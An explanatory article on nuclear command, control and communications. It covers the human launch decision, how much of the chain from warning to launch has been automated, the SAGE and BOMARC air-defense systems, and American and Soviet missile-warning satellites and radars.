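# Automated Nuclear Early Warning and Communications, and the Human Launch Decision

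## The steps between a missile warning and a nuclear launch

Nuclear early warning is the detection, by satellite or radar, of missiles or aircraft on their way to a target. It gives leaders some minutes to take shelter, move their forces or fire back. The sensors are part of what the US military calls nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which includes the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that connect leaders to nuclear forces. American NC3 grew piece by piece from the 1950s onward, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 individual systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

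Over the same decades, the nuclear powers automated much of the work of detecting an attack, combining sensor data and carrying orders to the forces, but people kept the decision to launch. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the American standard for this system as "always/never": a president's launch order must always get through, whatever the damage, and no weapon may ever fire by accident or without that order. These requirements conflict because equipment that carries an order faster and through fewer hands helps the order get through, but leaves fewer people to stop a fault in the same equipment.

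### From detection to launch

An American response to a missile attack would pass through six steps: detect, assess, confer, decide, relay the order, launch.

Infrared sensors on satellites first detect a ballistic missile by the heat of its engines, which burn for the first few minutes of flight. Ground radars detect the missile later, as it coasts. The warning system then produces a message that reports what was launched, when and from where. Machines do nearly all of this work, although under a 2011 military instruction, either the sensor system or its operator could release the message to the command centers (Hayes, 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*).

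In the assessment step, computers process the data in those messages. Human analysts then interpret it and weigh it against the international situation to judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is going. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a 2019 study for the Pentagon by Chambers, Warden and colleagues, describes this process. US rules also require dual phenomenology, meaning that two types of sensor using different physics, such as infrared and radar, must confirm the attack.

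Officials then discuss the assessment and any available intelligence on an emergency call, and produce a briefing on the threat and the possible responses. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, describes a call that starts among advisers and adds more senior people until, if the threat warrants it, the president joins. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officers would probably bring in the president at once.

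The president alone makes the decision, and no machine takes part in it. After hearing the briefing, the president picks a prepared strike plan, asks for a different one if time permits, or decides not to launch. The Congressional Research Service reports in its briefing on launch authority that some analysts put the time for this step at under 10 minutes.

To relay the order, officers at the Pentagon's command center first check the president's identity against a code. They then turn the president's choice into an Emergency Action Message, a short, coded and authenticated text. People start and check this step, while communications equipment transmits the message.

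Launch crews, in underground control centers or aboard submarines, receive the message and compare its codes with codes they keep in a safe. If the codes match, the crews unlock the weapons and launch the missiles. Each missile then guides itself to a target already stored in its memory, and nobody can call it back.

The six-step sequence is a simplification. Chambers and colleagues object to diagrams that run from alarm to launch as though each step led naturally to the next. In their account, officials go back and forth between assessing the situation and working out responses, and a launch order is one possible result, no more expected than any other. This objection applies most to a crisis that lasts hours or days. When missiles are already in the air, officials have much less time to go back and forth, and the six-step order fairly describes what has to happen.

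### Flight times, and why silo missiles create a hurry

If leaders want to fire before the first warheads land, all six steps must happen within the incoming missiles' flight time, which depends on the type of missile. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are based on land, with American ones in underground silos, and take about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) can be fired from much closer to their targets and may arrive in 15 minutes or less.

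Whether a president needs to fire quickly depends on which weapons the incoming warheads can destroy. Attackers know where missile silos are. According to Chambers and colleagues, the United States can detect a threat to its silo-based ICBMs, cannot move them out of the way, and has a command system built to allow prompt firing. A president could therefore face a choice between using those missiles and losing them. Submarines on patrol do not create this choice, because attackers cannot find them with present technology. Bombers are vulnerable on their bases, but with enough warning, crews can fly them elsewhere without attacking anyone.

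The pressure to fire also depends on the size of the attack. The United States keeps about 400 ICBMs, so a strike on a handful of silos would leave hundreds of them, as well as the submarines. Chambers and colleagues see little pressure to fire in that case. They expect strong pressure only in a massive strike on American nuclear forces that looked likely to succeed, and they judge such a strike extremely unlikely.

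Submarines do not remove a second pressure to launch quickly, because the crew of a surviving submarine still needs an order. An attack might kill the president or cut the links to the forces, so a president who thought the command system fragile might want to give the order while it still worked. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, treats the weakness of the command system as seriously as the exposure of the silos. He proposes eliminating the silo missiles and making protection of the command system the first priority of nuclear modernization.

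### Four ways to time a response

Strategists name the possible responses by how much of the attack has already happened when the order goes out.

| Term | What leaders have to go on | Enemy warheads exploded so far |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Sensor data alone | None |
| Launch under attack (official US term) | Sensor data showing enemy missiles in flight | None |
| Launch from under attack (Soviet term) | Sensor data, confirmed by the first nuclear explosions | Some, with more arriving |
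| Ride-out | The effects of the attack itself | All or most |

Launch under attack means firing ICBMs after the enemy has launched but before its warheads land. In practice that is close to launch on warning, and writers use the two terms loosely. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* reports official assurances that presidents need not rely on "launch-under-attack" but later describes US policy as maintaining a "launch on warning" posture. *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, an article in War on the Rocks, quotes a State Department denial that the United States has a launch-on-warning doctrine, with a bracketed note that the term is interchangeable with launch under attack. Chambers and colleagues use "employ before destruction" instead of either term.

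Translation also causes confusion, because Western writers often render the Russian term *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* as launch on warning. The specialist website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) published notes by Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s. Khromov separated three kinds of strike: *vstrechnyy udar*, before any impact; *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, after some warheads have struck and while others are still coming; and *otvetnyy udar*, retaliation after the attack. By his definition, the middle term means launch from under attack, and the explosions confirm that the attack is real. For any of these terms, in either language, it is useful to check whether a warhead has exploded before the order is given.

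American officials have usually played down the country's option to launch before impact and argued for retaliating after an attack, when there is more time to work out what happened (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). Chambers and colleagues likewise report that several administrations had a policy of not relying on the option. Blair, a co-founder of the disarmament movement Global Zero, disputes that the policy ever governed practice. He quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the US strategic forces, who said that at the operational level the military never accepted the idea of absorbing a first wave, and that its procedures pushed the president toward launching before the first warhead arrived.

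Butler's account is strong evidence about Cold War practice because he commanded the forces in question. The two accounts of recent practice differ. Blair wrote in 2018 that exercises still pressed the president for a fast answer. In 2019, Chambers and colleagues, who had interviewed 33 specialists, including retired commanders, found that training had become less focused on a large-scale attack. Much of the material that could resolve the disagreement is secret.

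### Who may give the order

In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, a power officials call sole authority. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Blair says the secretary of defense does not have to confirm the order, though many people believe otherwise. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

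Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects that legal doubts would more often lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Blair is more pessimistic about a rushed launch, because the Pentagon normally sends the launch message straight to the firing crews, and senior commanders receive it at the same time as everyone else.

The president's power to decide on a nuclear launch rests more on custom than on statute. Knight-Boyle traces its first written form to a paper the National Security Council adopted in 1948, which reserved the decision for the president, and notes that a 2024 Pentagon report to Congress reaffirmed it. President Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to hold this power and that he held it only because of history.

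Sole authority has not always made the president the only person who could release nuclear weapons. Blair writes that presidents from Eisenhower through Reagan authorized military commanders in advance to do so, and that the government rolled back the practice at the end of the Cold War. The president also cannot fire the weapons directly. The card a president carries, known as the "biscuit", only proves identity, and military command centers hold the codes that unlock the weapons. Below the president, a two-person rule bars any individual from acting alone.

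In the Soviet Union, a launch order probably required the agreement of several officials. Pavel Podvig, who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, wrote in reply to a reader that the general secretary of the Communist Party did not have sole authority and that the system's designers had made sure of this. He did not say who else had to agree. He was more definite that nobody could launch anything until a separate preliminary command had gone out.

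### Four things that "automation" can mean

People who argue about machines and nuclear launch often fail to distinguish between four changes. To see how they differ, suppose satellites detect 200 missiles rising from an adversary's territory.

When a computer merges the satellite reports, discards duplicates and draws 200 tracks on a screen, it automates the processing of information. The officers looking at the screen still have to judge whether the tracks are real and decide what to do about them.

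If the computer also gives advice, for instance that the attack is genuine and that a particular strike plan fits it best, it is making an automated recommendation. The president can formally reject the recommendation, but may not feel free to do so with a few minutes left and no independent way to check it. This is the reason for keeping recommendations separate from plain information.

The launch decision is automated only if a computer's output determines whether to fire and no one between the computer and the forces has the power to refuse.

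Automated execution begins after the decision to launch. A president might decide alone, and machines might then encode and transmit the order, unlock the missiles and fire them without a crew. A human would still make the decision, but removing the officers who now authenticate the order and carry it out would also remove several chances to notice a mistake or a forgery.

Official language does not always separate informing, recommending, deciding and executing. The 2022 US *Nuclear Posture Review*, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. This wording covers information and execution and assumes that the president decides. It does not mention recommendations, though these could arguably count as informing. It also cannot mean that people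 do all the informing, because machines already do much of the detection and data processing. Cortino and Murphy define "autonomous" command and control as a system that will carry out operations without human input, which covers both decision and execution. A network that sent a president's order to the missiles with no further human help would not meet this definition, because a person had supplied the input at the start.

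The history of nuclear warning and command raises two questions. Did the human decision limit how fast a nuclear state could respond, or did missile flight times, sensors, communications and launch procedures limit it? At which of the six steps did the nuclear powers stop automating, and what reasons did they give?

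## How SAGE automated air defense in the 1950s

American planners in the early 1950s feared a nuclear attack by Soviet bombers, and the US Air Force built its first large computerized warning system to defend against one. SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) collected radar reports from across the United States and part of Canada and merged them into one picture of the air. It then guided fighters and missiles toward hostile aircraft, but these weapons could not strike the Soviet Union.

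### The manual system

Before SAGE, people passed radar sightings along by voice. *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968), a manual for a later backup to SAGE, describes the routine at a radar station. An operator watched the screen for moving echoes and called out each aircraft's range and bearing. A plotter marked the position on a large vertical board, and the operator kept calling out new positions until the marks formed a track. Staff tried to identify the aircraft only after they had a track.

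This method worked for a few aircraft, but each additional one meant more calls and marks. Programmers built SAGE's control program around a 15-second radar sweep, according to *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (Earnest, Wong and Edwards, 1998), a public talk by two SAGE engineers and a historian. At that rate, reporting every new position of 50 aircraft by voice would take 200 calls a minute. In a mass raid, operators would have had to skip updates, and the board would have shown outdated positions for fast bombers.

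Visual reports were even slower. At its peak, the volunteer Ground Observer Corps had 305,000 people watching the sky from 8,000 posts and telephoning what they saw to the nearest air base. In the 1998 talk, the historian Edwards said that commanders ignored the calls, partly because the bombers would have arrived before anyone could check a report.

The radar network also had gaps. George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), inspected a radar station after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and found equipment left over from the Second World War. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which grew out of his campaign for better defenses, his committee concluded that a bomber could fly below the radar beams for the last tenth of its journey and have a clear path to almost any American city. Closing the gaps required many radars placed close together, no more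 than 25 miles apart in the first test network. But this produced far more reports, often of the same aircraft from several radars, and plotters could not merge them by hand. Valley's committee therefore wanted a central computer that could process the reports as they arrived. In September 1950, engineers sent a radar signal over a telephone line to Whirlwind, an experimental MIT computer, and watched a passing aircraft appear on its monitor.

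Air Force leaders were slow to accept the plan. McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE 1951-1958*, an official Air Defense Command history, reports claims that the radar network under construction in late 1950 would stop no more than 5 to 30 percent of an attacking force. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in 1953 that a defense able to stop 25 percent was highly capable, and that spending more on it could take money from the bombers that deterred an attack. A 1952 study group of scientists thought that distant radars and automatic communications could raise the share to 60 to 70 percent, which would still have let through enough atomic bombs to destroy many cities. The National Security Council approved automated data handling in October 1953, two months after news of a Soviet thermonuclear test.

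The University of Michigan proposed a less centralized alternative to MIT's plan, which would extend a British display system and let about 25 local centers run the air battle. Air Defense Command preferred Michigan's design, but in May 1953 the general in charge of development chose MIT's and declined to list his reasons. In *The Air Force Goes Digital*, an undergraduate thesis on the contest, Rozee (2015) attributes the choice more to MIT's connections and resources than to technical merit.

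### One bomber's path through SAGE

*Sage*, a paper by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, three of the system's designers, explains how the radar echo of a bomber approaching Boston from the sea would become a track on a screen. Equipment at the radar site turned the echo into a digital message and sent it over a telephone line, at 1,300 pulses per second, to a direction center, the windowless building from which Air Force personnel ran the defense of one region. Boston's was at Stewart Air Force Base in New York. Ships and radar aircraft farther out reported by teletype or voice, and people at the center punched those reports onto cards for the computer.

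A magnetic drum at the center stored each message with its arrival time, because the computer might not read it for several seconds. The computer converted reports from all the radars to one set of map coordinates, so two radars detecting the same bomber produced matching positions. It used these positions to update the bomber's track, a running record of its position and velocity. If the bomber crossed into another region, the computer automatically passed the track to that region's center.

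Operators watched the tracks on round screens that refreshed every two and a half seconds. Each operator could choose what to display, such as only hostile tracks. To select a spot on the screen, an operator held a light gun, a hand-held light sensor, against it, and the computer registered the position. Operators used the gun to start new tracks and, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, to assign identification numbers to aircraft.

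The computer also held the flight plans of expected friendly traffic. An operator compared the bomber's track with them and judged whether the aircraft was hostile. In a dramatized Air Force film of the period, which the Computer History Museum (2017) has transcribed, an alarm then sounds in the weapons section, where two senior officers assess the threat and give the track to a weapons director. The weapons director decides to send fighters and passes control of them to an intercept director.

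The computer then calculated the heading, speed and altitude that would bring a fighter to the bomber. At first, controllers read these instructions to the pilot by radio. Later, a data link sent them to a display in the cockpit. In one test, the computer steered a B-26 through its autopilot until the pilot could see the target, and the autopilot then completed the interception. The early guidance programs did not account for how widely a fighter had to turn, so programmers had to write a version that did. In the film, the fighters lock on to the bombers and fire rockets, and the computer guides the fighters home.

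Everett and colleagues wrote that SAGE responded within several seconds for weapons guidance and requested displays. For other functions, new data could take several minutes to pass through the whole system.

### What "semi-automatic" meant

The designers left people in most steps, but changed what they did there.

| Step | What the equipment did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Digitized radar echoes and sent them by telephone line | Reported by voice or teletype from ships and aircraft |
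| Tracking | Merged reports and updated positions and speeds | Started new tracks and monitored existing ones |
| Identification | Supplied flight plans for comparison | Judged whether an aircraft was hostile |
| Choice of weapon | Showed available weapons and predicted interception points | Decided whether to attack and with what |
| Guidance | Calculated headings and sent them to the interceptor | Supervised the interception, flew the fighter and fired its weapons |

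Everett and colleagues kept people in these roles because operators recognized some patterns faster than any computer of the time. The designers also thought that identifying aircraft and committing weapons took tactical judgment. This argument depends on the limits of 1950s computers, so it would weaken as computers improved. It differs from the later principle that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, however capable the computer is.

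Les Earnest, one of the engineers, said at the 1998 talk that SAGE could not launch weapons by itself. A weapons director always had to designate the target, and an intercept director then launched the missile or fighter. Edwards added that the designers had considered automatic launch.

SAGE automated much of the information processing and part of the execution of an order, but a person made the decision in between. It may also have come close to automating recommendations. IBM, which built the computers, describes a 1956 prototype that could calculate the most effective use of missiles and aircraft against an attack.

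### BOMARC

SAGE also took over the pilot's role with BOMARC, an unmanned missile for shooting down bombers. Air and Space Forces Magazine's *The Heyday of Nuclear Air Defense* gives its design range as 400 miles and its maximum altitude as 80,000 feet. It could carry a 6.5-kiloton nuclear warhead, about half as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The first BOMARC site became operational in September 1959 at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey.

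Crews kept the missiles lying flat in concrete shelters. The first model, the liquid-fueled BOMARC A, could launch within two minutes, and the solid-fueled BOMARC B within 30 seconds. According to Ray's *BOMARC and Nuclear Armament 1951-1963*, another Air Defense Command history, a launch required someone to operate a special switch at the SAGE direction center. Mechanical guards and seals covered these switches, and only the senior director and the senior weapons director had access to them. For the BOMARC A, people at the missile site also had to act.

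These switches gave two officers physical control of a launch. The legal authority to use the warhead still came from the president, who could grant it in advance.

After the officers gave the order, the shelter roof opened and a launcher raised the missile upright within seconds. The SAGE center sent the liftoff instructions and then guided the missile by radio for most of its flight. Near the target, the missile's own radar took over. The warhead armed only in this last phase, and a fuze set it off once the bomber was within range, without separate human approval.

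Engineers found several ways the equipment could have bypassed the officers. Earnest recalled that crews could put a group of missiles in test mode and send them simulated firing commands. If someone then switched the group back to operating mode without resetting each missile, all of them would rise and fire. Boeing, the manufacturer, quickly corrected the flaw.

Another fault came from a backup telephone line, which served the "always" half of the always/never standard but slightly weakened the "never" half. Two lines ran from the computer to each launch site, and if the first failed, a device at the site switched to the second. If both failed, the device amplified the noise on the line into a stream of random digits. One of Earnest's colleagues calculated that the stream would produce a valid firing command in a little over two minutes. A launch also required a direction, speed and altitude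 within a set time, which noise was very unlikely to supply, so the missile would stand up and then shut down. Earnest said this happened at a site near Washington two weeks after he published the analysis. His team changed the device to shut off when both lines were bad.

Earnest was speaking from memory about four decades later, but Ray's history documents a more serious weakness. In January 1962, a safety survey at Langley Air Force Base found that a disturbed or disloyal person who knew the system might be able to launch a BOMARC B alone, from either the missile site or the SAGE center. One method was to add a false hostile track to certain computer tapes. Officers relied on the computer's data when deciding whether to fire, and a person who could alter that data might be able to launch without them.

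As a stopgap, the Air Force required two knowledgeable people to be present whenever anyone worked on the vulnerable equipment. The permanent fix, in July 1963, was a blank telephone plug that blocked the launch circuit at the missile site. A red streamer at least ten inches long made the plug visible. The duty officer at the site had to pull the plug out by hand, on instructions from the SAGE center, before a missile could fire. Air Defense Command's *Interceptor Missiles in Air Defense 1944-1964* lists eight BOMARC B squadrons as ready at the end of 1964.

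### Size, cost and tests

SAGE was enormous for its time. Each direction center had two identical computers, so that one could take over within seconds if the other failed. Together they had 49,000 vacuum tubes and weighed 250 tons. According to Lincoln Laboratory, both were down at once for less than four hours a year, while most computers of the time were unavailable for weeks. The 1957 air-defense program had 75,000 instructions, and Edwards cites some estimates that the project employed a fifth of the world's programmers at its peak.

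The Air Force scaled back its plans for SAGE as costs grew. In January 1954, Air Defense Command wanted 46 direction centers, with the first working by January 1957, and expected them to cost $1.13 billion. The Air Force opened the first center in July 1958 and eventually had 24, along with three combat centers that supervised groups of them. Edwards estimates that the whole system cost between $4 billion and $12 billion in dollars from around 1960, and IBM cites a common estimate of $8 billion. These totals probably cover more than the 1954 figure did. A history by the Institute for Defense Analyses describes a general feeling after the 1953 decision that money was no object, and says the Defense Department later felt burdened by what it had promised.

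Lincoln Laboratory tested the idea on a smaller network around Cape Cod, which could follow 48 tracks and control 10 interceptors at once. In eight tests between November 1955 and January 1956, the Air Force sent 50 aircraft against Boston. The defenders sent up 62 interceptors, and 24 of them succeeded. By 1957, the laboratory reported an interception rate of almost 100 percent, provided that the raid did not require more interceptions than the system could direct. That condition matters because the main argument for SAGE was the danger of a mass raid.

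Critics doubt that SAGE would have worked in a war. Earnest, who spent about five years on the project, said that it could not track bombers that jammed its radars or dropped chaff, strips of material that produce false echoes. In his first week, a radar specialist told him that the system shut down under jamming. Engineers later added partial remedies, but he had a low opinion of them. Edwards said that many of the tests were fudged, and Rozee concludes that SAGE never worked.

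The tests showed that a computer could merge radar data and guide an interceptor to a target, so Rozee's verdict is too broad. The objection about jamming concerns whether the radars would have had usable data to send. That objection is still close to decisive for a wartime defense, because an attacker had every reason to jam. The buildings were also vulnerable to attack. MIT had recommended putting the computers underground, but the Pentagon chose concrete blockhouses on the surface to save money. Earnest said that a large fraction of them stood on bomber bases, which an enemy would attack first anyway.

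### The shift to missiles

By the time the Air Force completed SAGE in 1963, the main threat had moved from bombers to ballistic missiles. A line of radars across the far north was meant to give three to six hours' warning of a bomber attack, far longer than an ICBM's flight. Spotting ICBMs required different sensors, and neither fighters nor BOMARC could shoot them down. A missile could also destroy a direction center before any bomber came within range.

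Some officers had anticipated the threat from ballistic missiles. In October 1952, General Benjamin Chidlaw, the head of Air Defense Command, proposed developing the automated system for missile defense and using the simpler Michigan design against bombers. The Air Force rejected his proposal the following spring.

The Air Force began closing parts of SAGE almost as soon as the network was complete. The SAGE center at Minot, North Dakota, opened in June 1961 and closed in May 1963, and the nearby Grand Forks sector closed that July, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE)*. Other centers kept running because bombers still posed a threat, though a lesser one, and the last SAGE computers operated until the early 1980s.

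Missiles also changed what a leader would have to decide. SAGE's designers worked to shorten the delay between a radar echo and a usable track, and left the decision to attack to the directors. A director who chose wrongly might send a fighter after an airliner, but the fighter pilot could still look at the target and turn back. A mistaken BOMARC launch was more serious because it could set off a nuclear warhead over or near North America. Neither mistake would by itself have fired a weapon at the Soviet Union. SAGE is therefore good evidence that computers could gather and combine warning data faster, but little evidence about whether a faster decision to retaliate was possible or wise.

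The Air Force soon applied the same methods to the forces that would retaliate. In *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, a dissertation on these systems, Volmar (2019) counts nearly two dozen computerized command projects that the Air Force began in the late 1950s, most of them descended from SAGE. According to Edwards, SAGE's successors included the control system of the Strategic Air Command, which operated the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

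## How satellites and radars detect a missile attack

The United States and the Soviet Union built infrared satellites and large long-range radars that detect ballistic missiles at different points in flight.

### Infrared detection

A firing rocket engine leaves a plume of hot gas that shines brightly in the infrared. Podvig (1994), in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, calculated that a satellite can pick up this light without a very sensitive detector. It is harder to distinguish the plume from sunlight reflected off clouds and the ground.

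An American Defense Support Program (DSP) satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometers above the equator, where it stays over the same part of the Earth and scans it repeatedly. According to *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006), the models launched since 1989 carry a line of 6,000 infrared detectors. The satellite rotates so that this line sweeps across the whole visible face of the Earth every 10.24 seconds.

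A launch first appears as a hot spot that was absent on the previous sweep. Computers compare the spot's brightness with the usual background at that place, then check on later sweeps whether it is moving, which helps distinguish a missile from a forest fire. After several sweeps, they have a track and a record of how the brightness changed. Rocket engines differ in how brightly and how long they burn, so the computers can estimate the type of missile by comparing this record with stored signatures from earlier launches. The track also gives the missile's launch point and heading.

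The warning message contains these estimates and the time of launch. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the number of missiles and their trajectories could show whether a launch was a test or an attack.

Clouds can hide a missile early in its climb, and the computers need data from several sweeps, so a first report takes roughly a minute. When the engines shut down a few minutes into the flight, the plume disappears and a DSP satellite can no longer track the missile. A small error in the missile's estimated final speed or direction can move the predicted impact point a long way, so the satellite data give only a rough idea of the target.

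### Radar detection

A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes. The delay gives an object's distance, and the angle of the returning signal gives its direction. Repeated measurements give its speed.

Once a missile's engines have stopped, gravity is almost the only force on it until it falls back into the atmosphere. Its position and velocity at one moment therefore determine the rest of its path. A computer fits a trajectory to the radar measurements and extends it forward to predict where the object will land. If the path never meets the ground, the object is probably a satellite or debris. More measurements narrow the predicted impact area. Radars measure trajectories more accurately than early warning satellites do, and this accuracy also helps analysts estimate the size of an attack.

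The main limit on radar is the curve of the Earth. In a rough calculation, a warhead 1,000 kilometers up comes over a radar's horizon when it is about 3,400 kilometers away. An ICBM that covers 10,000 kilometers in 30 minutes crosses that distance in about 10 minutes, which agrees with Podvig's 1994 estimate for radars on the defender's own territory. A country can gain warning time by placing radars closer to the enemy's launch sites.

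| Sensor | First report of an ICBM | Warning time left |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellite | About 1 minute after launch | Almost 30 minutes |
| Forward radar | About 10 minutes after launch | Up to 20 minutes |
| Radar on home territory | About 20 minutes after launch | About 10 minutes |

These figures assume a 30-minute flight. For a submarine-launched missile, a satellite that can detect the launch gives 15 to 20 minutes.

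### Setting the detection threshold

Every sensor picks up things that are not missiles, so engineers have to choose how strong or how missile-like a signal must be before the system reports it. Lowering this threshold helps the system catch faint or partly hidden missiles but also produces more false detections.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose computers score each hot spot for its resemblance to a missile plume. Reflections of sunlight average 0 and real plumes average 6, and each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The sensor picks up a million reflections a day.

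| Threshold score | False detections | Real plumes missed on one sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 1,350 a day | 0.1 percent |
| 4 | About 32 a day | 2 percent |
| 5 | About 2 a week | 16 percent |

Waiting for another sweep works better than raising the threshold. If the threshold stays at 4 but the computers require two detections in a row, false detections fall to about one every three years, assuming errors on the two sweeps are independent. The system would miss about 5 percent of plumes on any one pair of sweeps, and the report would come 10 seconds later.

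The weakness of this calculation is that it assumes each sweep is an independent test. Sunlight can glint off a high cloud for many sweeps, so a glint that passes the test once may keep passing it. Adding a different type of sensor, an approach called dual phenomenology, gives better protection because a reflection that triggers an infrared detector should not produce a radar echo.

Engineers can use missile tests and space launches to estimate how many launches a system misses, but they cannot test it against a real attack. No country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so every alarm of such an attack has been false.

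### American sensors

The US Air Force began building the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) in 1958. It put the radars at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England to detect Soviet ICBMs early in their flight over the Arctic.

On October 5, 1960, with the network still incomplete, the Thule radar indicated a massive Soviet attack. The signals went to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command responsible for air defense. According to Wright (2015) in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, the system reported the attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* says a report of dozens of missiles sent NORAD to its highest alert level. Officials later found that the radar had picked up echoes from the Moon rising over Norway.

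A radio pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return. If a radar has sent more pulses in the meantime, its computer can match the echo to a later pulse and calculate a distance that is far too short. Because the Moon kept returning echoes, further measurements by the same radar could have made the false report look stronger. The 99.9 percent figure could cover only errors the designers had anticipated, and they had evidently not allowed for the Moon.

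BMEWS faced north, but Soviet submarines could fire from the Atlantic or the Pacific. Around 1980, the Air Force opened radars called PAVE PAWS at Cape Cod in Massachusetts and Beale in California to detect submarine-launched missiles. Each radar is a phased array, a fixed panel of many small antennas. A computer steers the beam by adjusting the timing of each antenna's signal, so the radar can switch direction almost instantly and follow many objects without turning a dish.

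In October 1979, before these radars opened, an older one at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered an object in space as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive. The Air Force later replaced the mechanically steered BMEWS radars with PAVE PAWS-type phased arrays. It also closed two southern PAVE PAWS sites and moved the radar from the Texas site to Alaska.

American work on infrared satellites began with an experimental program called MIDAS. The Air Force made 12 launches between 1960 and 1966. Three failed, and the other satellites gave only crude and limited coverage. DSP satellites entered service in the early 1970s and gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an ICBM attack. According to Podvig's 1994 article, the United States first became able to launch on warning in the mid-1970s, when DSP became operational.

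For most of the Cold War, the DSP network relied on three main positions, over the Soviet side of the globe, the Atlantic and the Pacific. By 2002 it had seven active satellites, and at least three of them covered most of the world's land at any moment. This overlap lets analysts check one satellite's data against another's, although all the satellites use infrared and could share the same weakness.

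The Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) is the successor to DSP. Hendrickx's *EKS*, an article from about 2021 on Russia's satellites, lists four SBIRS satellites over the equator, each with a scanning and a staring sensor. Three more scanning sensors flew on satellites in elongated orbits, which give a better view of the far north. Scanning sensors sweep a wide area for large missiles, while staring sensors watch a smaller area continuously and can detect dimmer missiles that burn only briefly. The United States launched one more equatorial satellite in 2021 and another in 2022.

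A few expensive satellites make an attractive target. Stein (2026), in *Taking LEO Off the Board*, writes that the Soviet Union developed antisatellite weapons to threaten the relatively few American warning satellites. The US Space Force is replacing SBIRS with a mixture of large and small satellites. The first large satellite, from the Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared program, was due to launch in 2025, but its launch was postponed to 2026. The Space Force's Space Development Agency is building a network of smaller satellites in low orbit and launched the first eight demonstration models in 2023 and 2024. Losing one small satellite would leave a smaller gap, but low satellites move quickly across the sky and must pass a missile's track from one to the next. SBIRS and the surviving DSP satellites were still the core of the system in 2026.

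### Soviet and Russian sensors

The Soviet Union began building its first missile warning radars in 1963 and 1964, at Olenegorsk in the far northwest and Skrunda in Latvia. Podvig (2002) concludes in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that their main job was probably to support Moscow's missile defenses. The Soviet Union had no plan for a combined warning network until 1972. That plan called for satellites and over-the-horizon radars to detect launches in the United States, and for other radars around the Soviet border to detect approaching missiles.

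Over-the-horizon radars bounce signals off the upper atmosphere to reach beyond the curve of the Earth, but the Soviet ones never worked well enough to play a significant part. The border radars worked better, and by January 1979 the Soviet Union had them operating at six sites, though with gaps in their coverage. Two larger radars, of a type called Daryal, opened in 1984 and 1985, five years late. Another, near Krasnoyarsk, would have closed a gap in the northeast, but it stood deep inside the country, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required such radars to stand at the edge and face outward. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to demolish the radar.

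The first Soviet warning satellites, called Oko, avoided bright clouds through their viewing angle. A DSP satellite points its sensor down at the Earth. An Oko satellite pointed its sensor past the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would appear against cold, dark space. This works only if the satellite is low in the sky as seen from the missile. Podvig's 1994 article gives the largest usable angle, α, as

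cos α = (R + H_clouds) / (R + H_burnout)

where R is the Earth's radius, H_clouds is the height of the highest clouds and H_burnout is the height at which the missile's engines stop. With a radius of 6,378 kilometers, clouds at 10 kilometers and burnout at 200 kilometers, α is about 14 degrees. Podvig uses a range of 12 to 15 degrees.

The satellites followed elongated orbits that took them almost 40,000 kilometers from the Earth. Each could detect launches from American ICBM bases for only about six hours a day. Four satellites could cover the bases around the clock, but the designers planned for nine so that several could watch at once in case direct sunlight or reflections off clouds blinded one. Poor handling of sunlight contributed to the false alarm of September 1983. The satellites could not detect missiles fired from submarines.

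Early Oko satellites broke down often. Of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if it lost contact with the ground. This destroyed 11 of the first 31 satellites before the designers removed the charge in 1983. The system entered full service in 1982 and reached its planned strength in December 1987, with nine satellites in highly elliptical orbits and one over the equator.

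Russia's network of early-warning satellites shrank after the Soviet Union broke up. In May 2001, a fire at the control center near Moscow cut contact with all four remaining satellites, and Russia recovered only one. The last of the old satellites stopped working in 2014, leaving Russia with none until it launched the first satellite of a new system, EKS, in November 2015.

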